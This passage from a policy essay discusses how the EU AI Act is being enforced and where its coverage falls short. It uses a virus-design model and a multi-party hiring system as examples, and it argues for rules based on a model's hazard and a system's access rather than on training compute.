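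Enforcement has begun on a small scale. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. That capacity seems a minimum for rules that depend on a computing threshold.

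### A virus model and a hiring system

A specialised model that designs virus genomes might have 10 billion parameters and be trained on two trillion tokens of genetic sequence. Its training would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which is just over the lower threshold and less than an eightieth of the higher one. It would probably not count as a general-purpose model, because it produces only genetic sequences and has a narrow range of tasks. In that case, its developer would have none of the duties that apply to general-purpose models.

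The Commission probably couldn't designate it as a systemic risk either, because the criteria for designation, though they mention biological sequences, apply only to general-purpose models. A research tool of this kind also wouldn't normally fall under the AI Act's high-risk uses. Laws against biological weapons would still apply to anyone who misused it, but the Act would do little to make the developer test it first.

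Suppose a recruitment firm builds a hiring system. The firm buys access to a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, adds a specialised model that transcribes interviews, and connects both to applicants' files and an email account. It then sells the system to employers under its own name.

| Who | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Documentation, evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports, all now enforceable |
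| Developer of the transcription model | Supplier of a specialised part | None of the duties for general-purpose models |
| Recruitment firm | Provider of the finished system | Transparency now, and high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Employer | Deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Deployers' duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 |

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* emphasises that the first developer's compliance does not cover the firm's system. The firm could also become a model provider if it retrained the general model heavily enough. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative threshold as a third of the computation used to train the original model, which is 10²⁵ operations in this case. Connecting a tool takes no training, so the firm could give the model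 access to a bank account or a laboratory without getting any closer to the threshold.

The firm would still be responsible for the finished system, which is sensible because only the firm knows all its parts. But its obligations would depend on the system's purpose. If the firm used the same models and connections to book travel, it would mostly have to meet transparency rules, even if the combined permissions were just as dangerous. The technical standards for applying the Act are also incomplete. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, adamleonsmith's summary of the paper of the same name, the drafts only partly cover human oversight, chains of action involving several parties, and agents whose behaviour changes during use.

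### Rules based on hazard and access

Extending the strictest rules to every specialised model and every connected system would close these gaps, but it would also burden much harmless software. The guidelines currently exclude models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or forecast the weather, and nobody would be safer if their developers had to write reports on catastrophic risk. Small firms would suffer most, because a report costs about as much to write for 100 customers as for a million. Tomašev and colleagues also want disclosure rules to consider a developer's size.

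There is a good case against applying safety rules to every model, but the rules can depend on hazard and access instead of generality. Hazard is what a model's skill could help someone do, and access is what the system can reach. A weather model is low on both. A model that could help someone create a dangerous virus has a high hazard even if it is connected to nothing, so its developer would have to test it and control who uses it. An ordinary language model with control of a power station has high access, so the duty would fall on whoever connected it. Even in biology, a rule based on the misuse ratings that the *International AI Safety Report* cites would exempt more than three-quarters of the leading tools.

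Hazard is harder to measure than computation. A developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance, and the EU guidelines require the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. Tests for dangerous abilities come later and can miss some of them. Regulators could use simple triggers to decide who has to test, such as training on the genomes of human viruses or permission to move large sums of money. Some harmless products would still need testing, but far fewer than under a rule that covered all specialised software.

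Rules based on access are also limited when agents from different providers meet online. Nugteren asks who is responsible for managing the risks in this case. Each owner can answer for the permissions they granted, but none can see what the whole group can do. Identity codes and shared records would help investigators reconstruct an accident. To prevent one, somebody would need the authority to interrupt other people's agents, as the exchange did when it paused trading in the 2010 flash crash.
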